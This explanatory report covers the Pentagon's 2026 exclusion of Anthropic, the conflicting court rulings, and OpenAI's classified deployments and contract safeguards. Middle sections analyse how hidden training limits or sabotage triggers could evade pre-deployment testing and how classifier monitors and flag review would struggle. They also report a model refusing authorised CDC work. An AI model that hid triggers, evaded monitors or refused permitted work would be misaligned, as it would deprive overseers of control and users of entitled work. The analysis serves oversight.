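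Anthropic's newer Mythos models may explain the difference, since the Department was removing the older models from its systems while at least one of its agencies was taking up a new one. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, more than five weeks after the ban, and later gave government partners access for cyber defence. Press reports in Lin's record said that the Department's National Security Agency had begun deploying it. One of the BBC's sources said that Pentagon staff had used Claude tools, including Mythos, throughout the dispute. In May Michael had called Mythos a "separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling.

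The Pentagon wanted the model removed and its supplier offered to help, but removal still took more than seven months. By contrast, the Fable 5 suspension took effect on Bedrock within a day at the developer's request.

The reverse case would have been much harder for Anthropic. If the company had decided that the Department was breaking the ban on autonomous warfare, it could only have complained, sued or withheld the next model. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests the government might have tried to force Anthropic to keep supplying new models.

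Anthropic also can't confirm that the Pentagon has stopped using its copies of Claude, because it can't send a test request to a classified network as it could to Bedrock. The Department stated that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products" but did not mention deleting the weights.

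## Two court rulings on whether the developer's remaining influence is a security risk

In March 2026 the Department of War excluded Anthropic under two laws, both of which let it bar a company it considers a "supply chain risk" from supplying sensitive computer systems. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, covers national security systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the second law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. On 27 August Judge Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the exclusion made under the first law. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion made under the second, by two votes to one.

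By then the government no longer claimed in either court that Anthropic could access a running copy of Claude on a Pentagon network. The judges had to decide whether a company that trains a model, and will train the next one, can be a security risk without such access.

### From the running model to the next version

The Pentagon's case rested on Emil Michael's four-page memo, dated 2 March, the Monday after Hegseth announced the exclusion. Michael was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The Department's rules assign such risk assessments to a different official, the under secretary for intelligence.

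The main concern in the memo was that Anthropic would disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its "redlines". Michael wrote that the risk had grown in stages as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for a role in approving operations, took the dispute to the press, and questioned the use of its technology in an operation. All of these are statements or requests by Anthropic's leaders, not facts about the software.

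On 17 March Michael told Lin's court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. Three days later Ramasamy denied under oath that the company had ever been able to do this. In his next declaration, on 24 March, Michael left the claim out and discussed only the risk in model updates. In a later brief the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". The concern was now that Anthropic would supply a "poisoned" new version.

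Lin counted this change among her reasons for thinking the official explanation was a pretext. A more charitable reading is that Michael misunderstood how Anthropic delivers its models and dropped the claim when he learned he was wrong. His memo had also already mentioned an "unapproved, vendor-side modification", though as a lesser concern, so the fear about updates was not new. But the Department could have cleared up any misunderstanding by asking Anthropic before it acted, and Lin held that it should have.

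### Why the second argument survives an air gap

The government developed its revised argument most fully at Lin's hearing on 30 July. According to Parloff's live notes, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the government's lawyer, James Harlow, compared Claude with a rifle. The Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check that the maker followed its specifications, but nobody can read a frontier model's weights and list what it will refuse. Harlow argued that Anthropic could adopt a new policy position and build it into any new version of the model as a guardrail, with or without telling the Department.

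An air gap does not protect against this, because a limit learned in training is already in the file that the operator carries across the gap and installs. The developer needs no connection afterwards.

But the same reasoning applies to any company's model. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" system, so replacing it with a model from OpenAI or Google would still leave the Pentagon with a model it could not inspect. According to the government, Anthropic was different because officials had stopped trusting it. The Department can also refuse a new version and keep the one it has tested. Harlow answered that the Department needs the latest models, which is probably true, but a customer that chooses when to install an update has time to examine it first.

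### How much testing can catch

Lin gave weight to the tests that each new model must pass before the Department uses it, but her order does not say how many prompts the testers try. If the test prompts are a fair sample of real requests, the number matters in a simple way:

chance of meeting a hidden limit = 1 − (1 − share of requests affected)^(number of test prompts)

If a limit affects one request in 100, a test of 2,000 prompts will almost certainly encounter it. If the limit affects one request in 10,000, the same test has only an 18 per cent chance of including an affected request, and the testers would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95 per cent chance. A site with 20,000 requests a day would encounter that limit about twice on the first day.

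Tests should therefore find broad limits, such as a refusal to discuss weapons, but can easily miss narrow ones. Testers can improve their odds more efficiently by writing extra prompts about the tasks that matter most than by adding prompts at random.

Deliberate sabotage is harder to find, because a saboteur would choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. A secret phrase of five words drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10²⁰ possible forms, so a million random guesses would almost certainly miss it. But Anthropic cannot type the phrase into a system on an air-gapped classified network. It would need a trigger that occurs without its involvement, such as a date, a country or a type of target, and testers can vary these in their prompts. The trigger would have to be rare enough for the tests to miss, yet certain to appear in the operation that the saboteur wanted to spoil.

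Testers also have to recognise a bad answer. A refusal is easy to spot, but a model that quietly ranked the right target third instead of first might just look mediocre. Comparing its answers with those of other models and of people helps only if the difference is large enough to notice.

Testing can therefore ease concerns about ordinary built-in limits, but it does little to ease concerns about a skilled saboteur, because no realistic test could prove that a model contains no sabotage. The outcome in court thus depended heavily on what each law required the government to show and on whether Anthropic's conduct gave officials reason to suspect it.

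### The evidence about Anthropic's conduct

The government's best evidence was that the software itself had refused to do authorised work for the CDC in 2025. Harlow told Lin that a guardrail had blocked a permitted use, and that the Pentagon feared the same could happen when lives were at stake. Lin replied that the CDC had been using the commercial model. She did not say in her order whether the refusals came from the model's training or from the commercial service's separate safeguards. Only refusals learned in training would persist when a model is moved to a closed network.

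The incident shows that an official may discover a limit only partway through the work, but not that Anthropic hides such limits. Its chief executive, Amodei, discussed the problem with Michael by email and told him it was almost solved.

The alleged request for a telephone call was weaker evidence. Michael's memo said that Anthropic had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain", by which he meant the telephone calls to request exceptions that were discussed in December 2025. By his own account, such a call would have allowed an exception to a prohibition that otherwise had none. A commander could still reasonably object to asking a company for permission during an operation. But the prohibition existed only in the contract, so the request is weak evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a system.

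The two sides also disagreed about what an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor during an operation. Lin asked whether the executive might simply have been asking if Claude was a good tool for the job. Harlow said that the record ruled this out, but that the question was not suitable for the public record. He argued that such questions reflected a "corporate moral judgment" that Anthropic might build into a future version. The government could not inspect the next model, so it judged that model by the attitudes of the people who would train it.

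Mongan, Anthropic's lawyer, answered that a company planning to corrupt its product would have accepted any contract terms and kept quiet, whereas Anthropic had argued openly about two restrictions and risked its business over them. The argument is persuasive about Anthropic's intentions in early 2026, but less so against the fear that the company might later train the model to follow its principles more strictly and regard this as an improvement.

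Some of Anthropic's best evidence came from the Pentagon's conduct. Lin reasoned that Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a danger to it. The threat does not strictly contradict the decision to exclude the company, since a customer can depend on a product and distrust its maker. But forcing Anthropic to supply its next model would have made little sense if officials believed the company would sabotage it.

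Michael's email of 4 March is harder to explain. The day after Hegseth formally excluded the company, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract. A contract could have settled how the Department was allowed to use Claude, but it would not have shown what was in the weights. The government had argued that Anthropic could secretly change the model whatever the contract said.

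### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that § 3252 is about covert acts and hacking. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking probing questions or stubbornly insisting on contract terms. Even while giving officials the greatest deference, she found that the government had no "articulable basis" for expecting sabotage. The Department could also have removed Claude through ordinary purchasing rules, with Anthropic's help.

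She also found procedural faults. The law requires the secretary to explain to Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees without this explanation.

Two of her findings rest on the Constitution. She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. Besides the formal exclusion, her case covered Trump's order to every federal agency and Hegseth's announcement that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no law authorised the ban on contractors.

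Lin decided that Anthropic was entitled to have the exclusion cancelled and to an injunction against it. Like her March order, the ruling leaves the Pentagon free to stop using Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had leaned towards the government from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the hearing in May, Judge Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

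Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote for the D.C. Circuit majority, which found "ample support" for the Department's conclusion that continued use of Claude was a risk. The majority first noted that Anthropic freely admits to building restrictions into Claude to stop it from doing certain things. It added that these restrictions had stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". It also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's contractual prohibitions covered an overseas operation, which had left the Department unsure whether Claude would do what it needed.

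Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform authorised work, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Such manipulation would not require access to a running model. The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but in its view the law depends on what the company does, whatever its reasons.

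The D.C. Circuit's test was also easier for the government to meet. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was involved. It is hard to show that fear of a flaw that can't be tested for is unreasonable. Lin, by contrast, wanted a concrete reason to expect sabotage, which the government could not give her.

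The majority's factual account is weaker than its reading of the law. The only refusals Lin describes are the CDC's, and the majority's description of the overseas operation is hard to reconcile with her findings about the executive's question.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory "push updates". On these networks, however, Anthropic can only offer a new model, which the Department may decline. The majority's argument is stronger if it rests on training alone, because a developer decides what the model will refuse, and the customer may not learn every refusal before relying on it.

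The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* had similarly argued that a supplier's power to withhold or alter an important technology is a risk even if the supplier intends no sabotage. The institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government, was concerned with who should control the conduct of war.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read § 4713 as requiring the same malicious intent as § 3252 and would have found that § 4713 gave the Department no authority to exclude Anthropic.

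### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

The two laws use similar words, and the differences between them decided much of the case.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" the system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product |
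| To what end | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product or its information |
| How the court read it | Covers covert, hostile acts | Covers control over the product, whatever the motive |

Suppose a developer trains a model never to choose a target without human approval, and tells the Pentagon so before delivery. Under Lin's reading of § 3252, the developer is not an adversary and has subverted nothing. Under the majority's reading of § 4713, the developer is a person who has shaped the product's design so that it will not do something the customer wants. Both laws would probably apply if the developer had secretly added a limit to spoil an operation. The rulings differ on limits that the developer imposes openly or in good faith.

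The majority took "otherwise manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which quotes Anthropic's later filing. The statute's use of "any person" instead of "an adversary" supports the majority, since Congress seems to have left out the requirement of hostility. Henderson's side also has a textual argument, because courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things like those before it, and in § 4713 "otherwise manipulate" follows sabotage and malicious additions.

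The majority's reading is very broad, because every software company arranges how its product works and developers of commercial frontier models commonly train them to refuse some requests. The main limits on the law are then that an official must first find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. Officials may be unlikely to make those findings about a company that accepts the Pentagon's contract terms, even if its model has the same kind of trained refusals as Claude.

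Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, and the rulings are compatible on what the statutes mean. They are harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, while the majority found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Lin thought Anthropic should have had a hearing first, while the majority was satisfied with prompt notice and a chance to object afterwards. Part of the difference is that Lin was judging a wider set of actions, including the presidential order.

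### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider the case or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at "hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively covers every government contractor. It also complained that the government had skipped the law's notice requirements and ignored direct evidence of retaliation.

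The complaint about notice may be the most promising. The majority treated the missing steps as harmless because it reasoned that a hearing would not have changed Hegseth's decision. In August the same court had refused to make that kind of assumption in a case about Hesai, a Chinese company, and Lin relied on that decision.

The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request still appeared to be pending at the start of December. If the court denies it, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

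In California, it is uncertain whether the government has appealed Lin's ruling, though Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said that observers expected it to. The government had already appealed her temporary March order, and both sides had agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The Pentagon can keep Claude off its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their Pentagon work until a higher court intervenes. Other federal agencies can still use Anthropic's models, because the D.C. Circuit's ruling applies only to the Pentagon's exclusion.

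## OpenAI models at Los Alamos and on Pentagon networks

On 27 February 2026, hours after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, OpenAI announced an agreement to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said it would run the safety stack there itself, whereas Anthropic could not read the risk scores that Claude Gov recorded. In 2025, OpenAI had already put a model on a classified government network at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico by installing the weights on the laboratory's supercomputer.

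### The Venado supercomputer

Los Alamos looks after American nuclear weapons together with two other laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported in January 2025 that OpenAI and Microsoft would install o1, or another of OpenAI's reasoning models, on the Los Alamos supercomputer Venado. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia chips that each combine a main processor with a GPU, and according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) it was then the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world.

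In May 2025 OpenAI staff brought the weights of o3, a successor to o1, to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, accompanied by armed guards, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. OpenAI has not published o3's size, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up about a terabyte, which fits on one portable drive.

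The guards protected the weights on the road, but once the weights arrived, OpenAI depended on the laboratory's own guards, vetting and administrators. Neither Los Alamos nor Vox mentions encrypted weights, attestation or an expiry date. Los Alamos can probably keep thieves out better than almost any other customer, since it stores records of nuclear tests in the same computing complex. But that security gives OpenAI no control over what the laboratory does with the weights.

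Scientists at all three laboratories use the model from their desktop computers, much as the public uses ChatGPT. They can send it prompts but don't need access to the weights. Presumably only Venado's administrators can copy the files. Neither account explains whether Microsoft kept any role after the installation.

Los Alamos moved the whole Venado supercomputer, with the model on it, to a classified network. Accounts differ on when. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), published on 8 May, describes the move as under way. On 28 August the laboratory said it had happened "earlier this year", while Vox dates it to August. These dates are consistent if the move took several months. The move cut off some unclassified research projects that had been using Venado. Los Alamos planned two new supercomputers for 2026, one for weapons research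 and one for less sensitive science.

The laboratory now uses Venado for work such as studying how plutonium ages. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing there, told Vox he was surprised by "how fast people became dependent on" OpenAI's model. If OpenAI ever wanted the model back, it would have to ask the staff who depend on it, because only they can delete it.

Venado has no link to the internet, so no prompts reach OpenAI automatically. It is unclear how o3's trained refusals affect the laboratory's work. A model trained for the public should decline many questions about nuclear weapons, which Los Alamos scientists work on every day. Either o3 sometimes refuses their questions, or OpenAI or the laboratory has adjusted it. Vox reports that data from more than 1,000 American nuclear tests is now used to train AI, but does not identify the models. If the laboratory fine-tuned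 o3 on that data, the refusals could weaken, and OpenAI might not learn of it. Officials did not let Vox's reporter question the model.

Public accounts do not show how OpenAI replaces an older model on Venado. The January 2025 plan left the choice of model open, which let OpenAI deliver o3 instead of o1. Vox's reporter visited in January 2026, eight months after the briefcases arrived, and did not mention any model newer than o3. A replacement would presumably need another courier and the laboratory's approval.

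### The Pentagon agreement

OpenAI had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes since the summer of 2025. The February agreement extended this work to classified networks. Fortune (2026) reported that before the announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was willing to write the company's "red lines" into the contract. The three red lines prohibit mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as scoring citizens for "social credit".

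OpenAI and the Pentagon made the deal quickly, and Altman himself called it "definitely rushed". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (2026) reported that they had apparently not yet signed a formal contract when he announced it, although the amended contract that the government later released is dated the day of the announcement. After critics attacked the wording on surveillance, Altman went to Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, to rework it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI published the additions on 2 March, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), citing Axios, reported that the revised agreement was still unsigned the next day.

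OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims that the agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. OpenAI argues that other developers relied mainly on usage policies. The company also says it had held back from a classified contract because its safeguards were not ready. That can only be true of the Pentagon, since o3 was on a classified network at Los Alamos by August 2025. OpenAI may have thought a few laboratories of vetted scientists needed fewer safeguards than a defence ministry, but it does not make this distinction.

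| Claimed safeguard | What it requires on a classified network | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-only deployment | The weights stay in a data centre, and no weapon acts on the answers by itself | OpenAI's description only |
| Safety stack run by OpenAI | OpenAI's cleared staff can read flags, and the Department lets updates in | Nothing; the government redacted the contract's oversight section |
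| Cleared OpenAI staff | They see how people use the model and may report or stop a breach | That the contract provides for embedded engineers |
| Contract wording | Both sides read it the same way, and later changes in law don't loosen it | The clauses that OpenAI chose to publish |
| Right to terminate | OpenAI learns of a breach, and whoever runs the machines switches the model off | Only an announced termination |

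### Cloud-only deployment and weapons

OpenAI will not put its models on edge devices such as drones. It reasons that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, so a cloud deployment cannot power one.

The conclusion does not follow if the weapon has a data link, because a drone could send a picture to the data centre and receive a target in return. If the signals went through a satellite in geostationary orbit, the picture and the reply would together spend about half a second in transit, and the model might take several seconds to answer. That is fast enough to choose which of several parked trucks to hit. It is too slow for steering in the last moments of an attack, but simpler software on the drone could do that. The main obstacle is jamming, because an enemy who breaks the link disables the weapon. Keeping the model in the cloud therefore makes this kind of weapon less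 dependable, but a military fighting a weak opponent might accept that.

Language models already assist targeting from data centres. The Wall Street Journal reported in March that American forces used Claude for "target identification" in the bombing of Iran. A model cannot determine whether a person or a program will act on its answer. OpenAI's best reply is that its confidence rests not on the architecture alone but also on the safety stack, the contract, existing law and its own staff.

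Keeping the model in a data centre means that a fix has to reach fewer places and copies do not end up on hundreds of vehicles. How much control this gives OpenAI depends on who runs the data centre, which OpenAI does not specify in its account of the agreement. At the time of the deal, OpenAI's models were not yet available on the Amazon cloud that the government uses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. By May, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had signed agreements for classified networks alongside OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals*.

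### What happens to a flagged prompt

OpenAI says its architecture will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines, by running and updating classifiers. Suppose an analyst on a secret network gives the model location records that the Department bought from a data broker and asks which phones visited two addresses last month.

The classifier has to run inside the network because the prompt cannot leave it. If the classifier flags a prompt, the flag is probably classified too, since it reveals what the analyst is working on. OpenAI's ordinary reviewers can't see it. A cleared OpenAI researcher could, but only with an account on that network and permission to know about that operation, both of which the Department grants. Otherwise, the flag goes to the cloud company's cleared staff or the Department's own security office, or nobody sees it. OpenAI has not published which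 of these applies, or whether its classifiers can block a prompt or only record it.

The researcher then has to decide whether the phones belong to Americans. The records may not show this, and the text may not include the analyst's purpose.

The volume of requests makes review harder. Suppose users send 100,000 requests a day, of which ten cross a red line. A good classifier might catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag one in 100 of the rest. Reviewers would then receive about 1,009 flags a day, nine of them real. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 84 hours, a full day's work for ten or eleven cleared people. Raising the classifier's threshold would reduce the number of flags but let more real breaches through.

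The Department tested each new version of Claude before using it. If it tests new classifiers the same way, OpenAI's fixes will arrive late, as at any closed site. If OpenAI can change the classifiers whenever it likes, it can interrupt military work, which is the power Michael accused Anthropic of holding. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over the stack. But Engadget reported that Jeremy Lewin, a senior government official, described the arrangement as including "mutually agreed upon safety mechanisms", which suggests that the Department has a say.

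Amodei wrote in his leaked memo that OpenAI's contract was 80 per cent safety theatre, The Decoder reported. He was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business, and his figure is rhetoric. But the difficulties with flagged prompts give the charge some weight as it applies to the safeguards against surveillance and autonomous weapons, where a breach depends on facts outside the text. A classifier is more useful against requests that are dangerous whatever their purpose, such as instructions for making a nerve agent, but none of OpenAI's red lines concerns such requests.

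OpenAI replies that several layers of protection work better than a usage policy alone. This is a fair comparison with Claude Gov if the layers exist as OpenAI describes them. On the night of the deal, Altman spoke of technical safeguards that OpenAI would build.

### Cleared staff

OpenAI promises that cleared engineers will help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop". The contract papers confirm the promise about engineers. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Under the 27 February amendment, OpenAI embeds engineers with the military to help government employees install and use its system. These engineers can work at combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in each region.

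Having engineers at military headquarters should tell OpenAI more about how its models are used than Anthropic knew about the use of its own. After an American airstrike on the first day of the Iran war killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part, and he said he did not know. In such a case, an engineer at the relevant headquarters might know.

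It is less certain that this person could do anything about it. The published duties are to help customers use the model, not to police them. An engineer who saw a breach could not describe it to uncleared colleagues in San Francisco. The natural places to complain would be inside the Department, which also controls the engineer's clearance. To serve as a safeguard, the staff would need a written right to report to cleared managers at OpenAI and a way to pause the service. The published parts of the contract provide neither, though the unpublished parts might.

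Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that such close cooperation casts doubt on the limits the companies say they have set. A company could work closely with the military and still enforce its terms, but the embedded engineers, who are best placed to notice a breach, are also there to make the product succeed.

### The contract's wording

The published clause lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes", close to the phrase Anthropic refused to accept, and then adds limits that are narrower than OpenAI's red lines. OpenAI says nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the clause says only that the system may not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. If policy allowed a defensive battery to fire at incoming missiles without a human decision, the clause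 would not prohibit the model from directing it.

OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Department could not loosen the limits by rewriting its own rules. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for one document, the Department's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which it cites for testing requirements. The clause on human control refers to law and policy without a date. The surveillance clause lists statutes such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but the year is part of the statute's name, and Congress has amended the law many times since. Wording that ties the limits to current law may exist elsewhere in the contract. When The Intercept (2026) asked for specific language in March, an OpenAI spokeswoman sent links to Altman's public statements.

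The surveillance wording improved more. The first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", a phrase that arguably left out data anyone can buy. Amodei had objected that existing law allows mass surveillance through commercial data sets. The March addition meets this objection by barring deliberate tracking of Americans, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The meaning of "intentionally" and "deliberate" can still be disputed. An analyst searching for one foreign agent in the location records of 50,000 Americans could claim to be tracking only the agent.

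OpenAI also said the Department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement, but the contract language OpenAI published with this statement does not include that promise. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, reported that OpenAI had an active $3.5 million contract at the time to provide training on its AI platform to Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. Cyber Command is not an intelligence agency, so the contract does not break the assurance. But Paul Nakasone, now on OpenAI's board, used to lead the command and the NSA at the same time, and it is hard for outsiders to check that two organisations that have shared a director stay separate.

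OpenAI's terms may also not cover models that the Pentagon gets through Microsoft. TechRadar reported that when OpenAI's policy still prohibited military use, the Pentagon could use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure, which did not apply that policy. The same could happen on classified networks unless Microsoft's contract for them includes OpenAI's limits.

### Termination

OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government violated it, "as with any contract", though it does not expect to. It would first have to learn of the violation through the flags and staff already described, and then get the model shut off. Anthropic needed one request to Amazon to close Fable 5 to every Bedrock customer, but that request had a government order behind it. OpenAI would be asking a cloud company to cut off the government, possibly during a war, over evidence that the cloud company might not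 be allowed to see.

Lost revenue probably wouldn't deter OpenAI from terminating its agreement, since Poulson reported that the Pentagon had committed only $2 million under the 2025 prototype contract. The government's treatment of Anthropic is a stronger deterrent. Termination would be the easiest of the five safeguards for outsiders to observe because it would be hard to hide, but it would come only after the other four had worked.

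### Evidence since the agreement

The documents The Intercept obtained are the best independent evidence so far. The February amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The heading is consistent with OpenAI's claim to have negotiated a monitoring role, but it could also refer to the government's own oversight of the system. The released documents for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the comparison is weak because the government had not yet produced those companies' contracts for classified networks.

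However, Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, found a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" in a version of the contract numbered P00003, which was among the papers released to The Intercept. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted that version. OpenAI said that the Department had proposed the wording in a draft, that the company had rejected it, and that the final contract does not contain it. The Intercept's request had excluded drafts, and none of the released papers is labelled a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the text was the signed version, then retracted this hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

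Even if both sides signed the clause, the 27 February amendment may have replaced it. By OpenAI's own account, though, the Department wanted a model that seldom refuses, and the Department's users would encounter OpenAI's classifiers every day. If they complained about blocked requests, OpenAI would have to choose between satisfying its customer and keeping its safeguards, and the public would not see that choice.

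Later statements add little. In June the Department was still testing OpenAI's models as replacements for Claude on classified systems, so the safety stack may have handled few real operations in the first few months. In July OpenAI restated the three red lines as terms of its existing contracts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Tucker's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that the Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work, a separate deployment, at the end of August after months of security testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company monitors its frontier models across "most" internal and external settings. Classified networks may well be among the exceptions.

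Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that independent assessment would serve the public better than companies' reports on their own products. In this case, the auditor would need a security clearance. They could send the deployed model a few hundred prompts that cross each red line, count how many the classifiers flag, and trace who received each flag and how long it took. OpenAI's account of the agreement does not describe such a test.

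## Government contract terms that limit the developer's say

OpenAI's claim to "full discretion" over its safety stack is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's buying policy. In a Department of War (2026) strategy memorandum dated 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He also wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Pentagon negotiators had asked Anthropic for nearly the same terms the previous autumn, and the memorandum made them a requirement for every supplier.

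The phrase "any lawful use" removes the developer's say without any change to the software. On Claude Gov, only the usage policy covered the purpose of a request. Under "any lawful use", the Department's lawyers decide whether a purpose is acceptable, and the developer can object only if the use is illegal.

How much the developer gives up depends on what the law forbids. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Department from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, and that the Department regularly buys commercial data sets containing Americans' personal data. Anthropic's two prohibitions covered these subjects.

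The Department's Directive 3000.09 restricts autonomous weapons by requiring designers to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But the Department can rewrite its directives, so a developer that relies on one depends on its customer not to change it. In June 2026 the president ordered the Department to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

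### New models within 30 days

Hegseth also told the Department's digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and made this a "primary procurement criterion". Google took at least 140 days to bring Gemini 2.5 Pro to air-gapped customers in 2025, so the target is ambitious.

Installing every new release also increases the developer's influence, because the customer is exposed to the developer's training decisions each time, rather than once in two years if it kept a single tested model. The Department's policy is to install new versions sooner, which leaves less time to look for the hidden limits that its own lawyers warned of in court.

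Detecting a limit that affects one request in 10,000 takes 30,000 prompts. If a person needs two minutes to judge each answer, that is 1,000 hours of work for every new model from every supplier, or about six people working full time for a month. The Department could afford this, but Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" and created a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

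Competition between suppliers may weaken developers' limits even where the contract permits them. Hegseth ordered the Department to base funding decisions mainly on how much people use each AI system and how much it helps their missions. A model that blocks one request in 20 will probably lose users to a rival that blocks one in 200. The Department could then drop the stricter model without arguing with its developer about the limits.

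### The agreements of 1 May 2026

On 1 May the Department of War announced agreements to put AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks. The first announcement named Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, and Oracle joined later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). SpaceX was included because it now includes xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In its official release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, the Department gave the purpose as "lawful operational use" and promised to avoid "AI vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier.

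Not all of these agreements were contracts. A Pentagon official said that some companies had active contracts and others would sign them later, according to the Miami Herald.

Three of the eight (Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle) are mainly cloud companies, which often supply models that other firms trained. The developer may then have no contract with the Pentagon. If a cloud company promises the Pentagon "any lawful use" of a model whose developer forbids some lawful uses, it can't honour both agreements. It would have to negotiate an exception with either the developer or the Pentagon, which is its customer.

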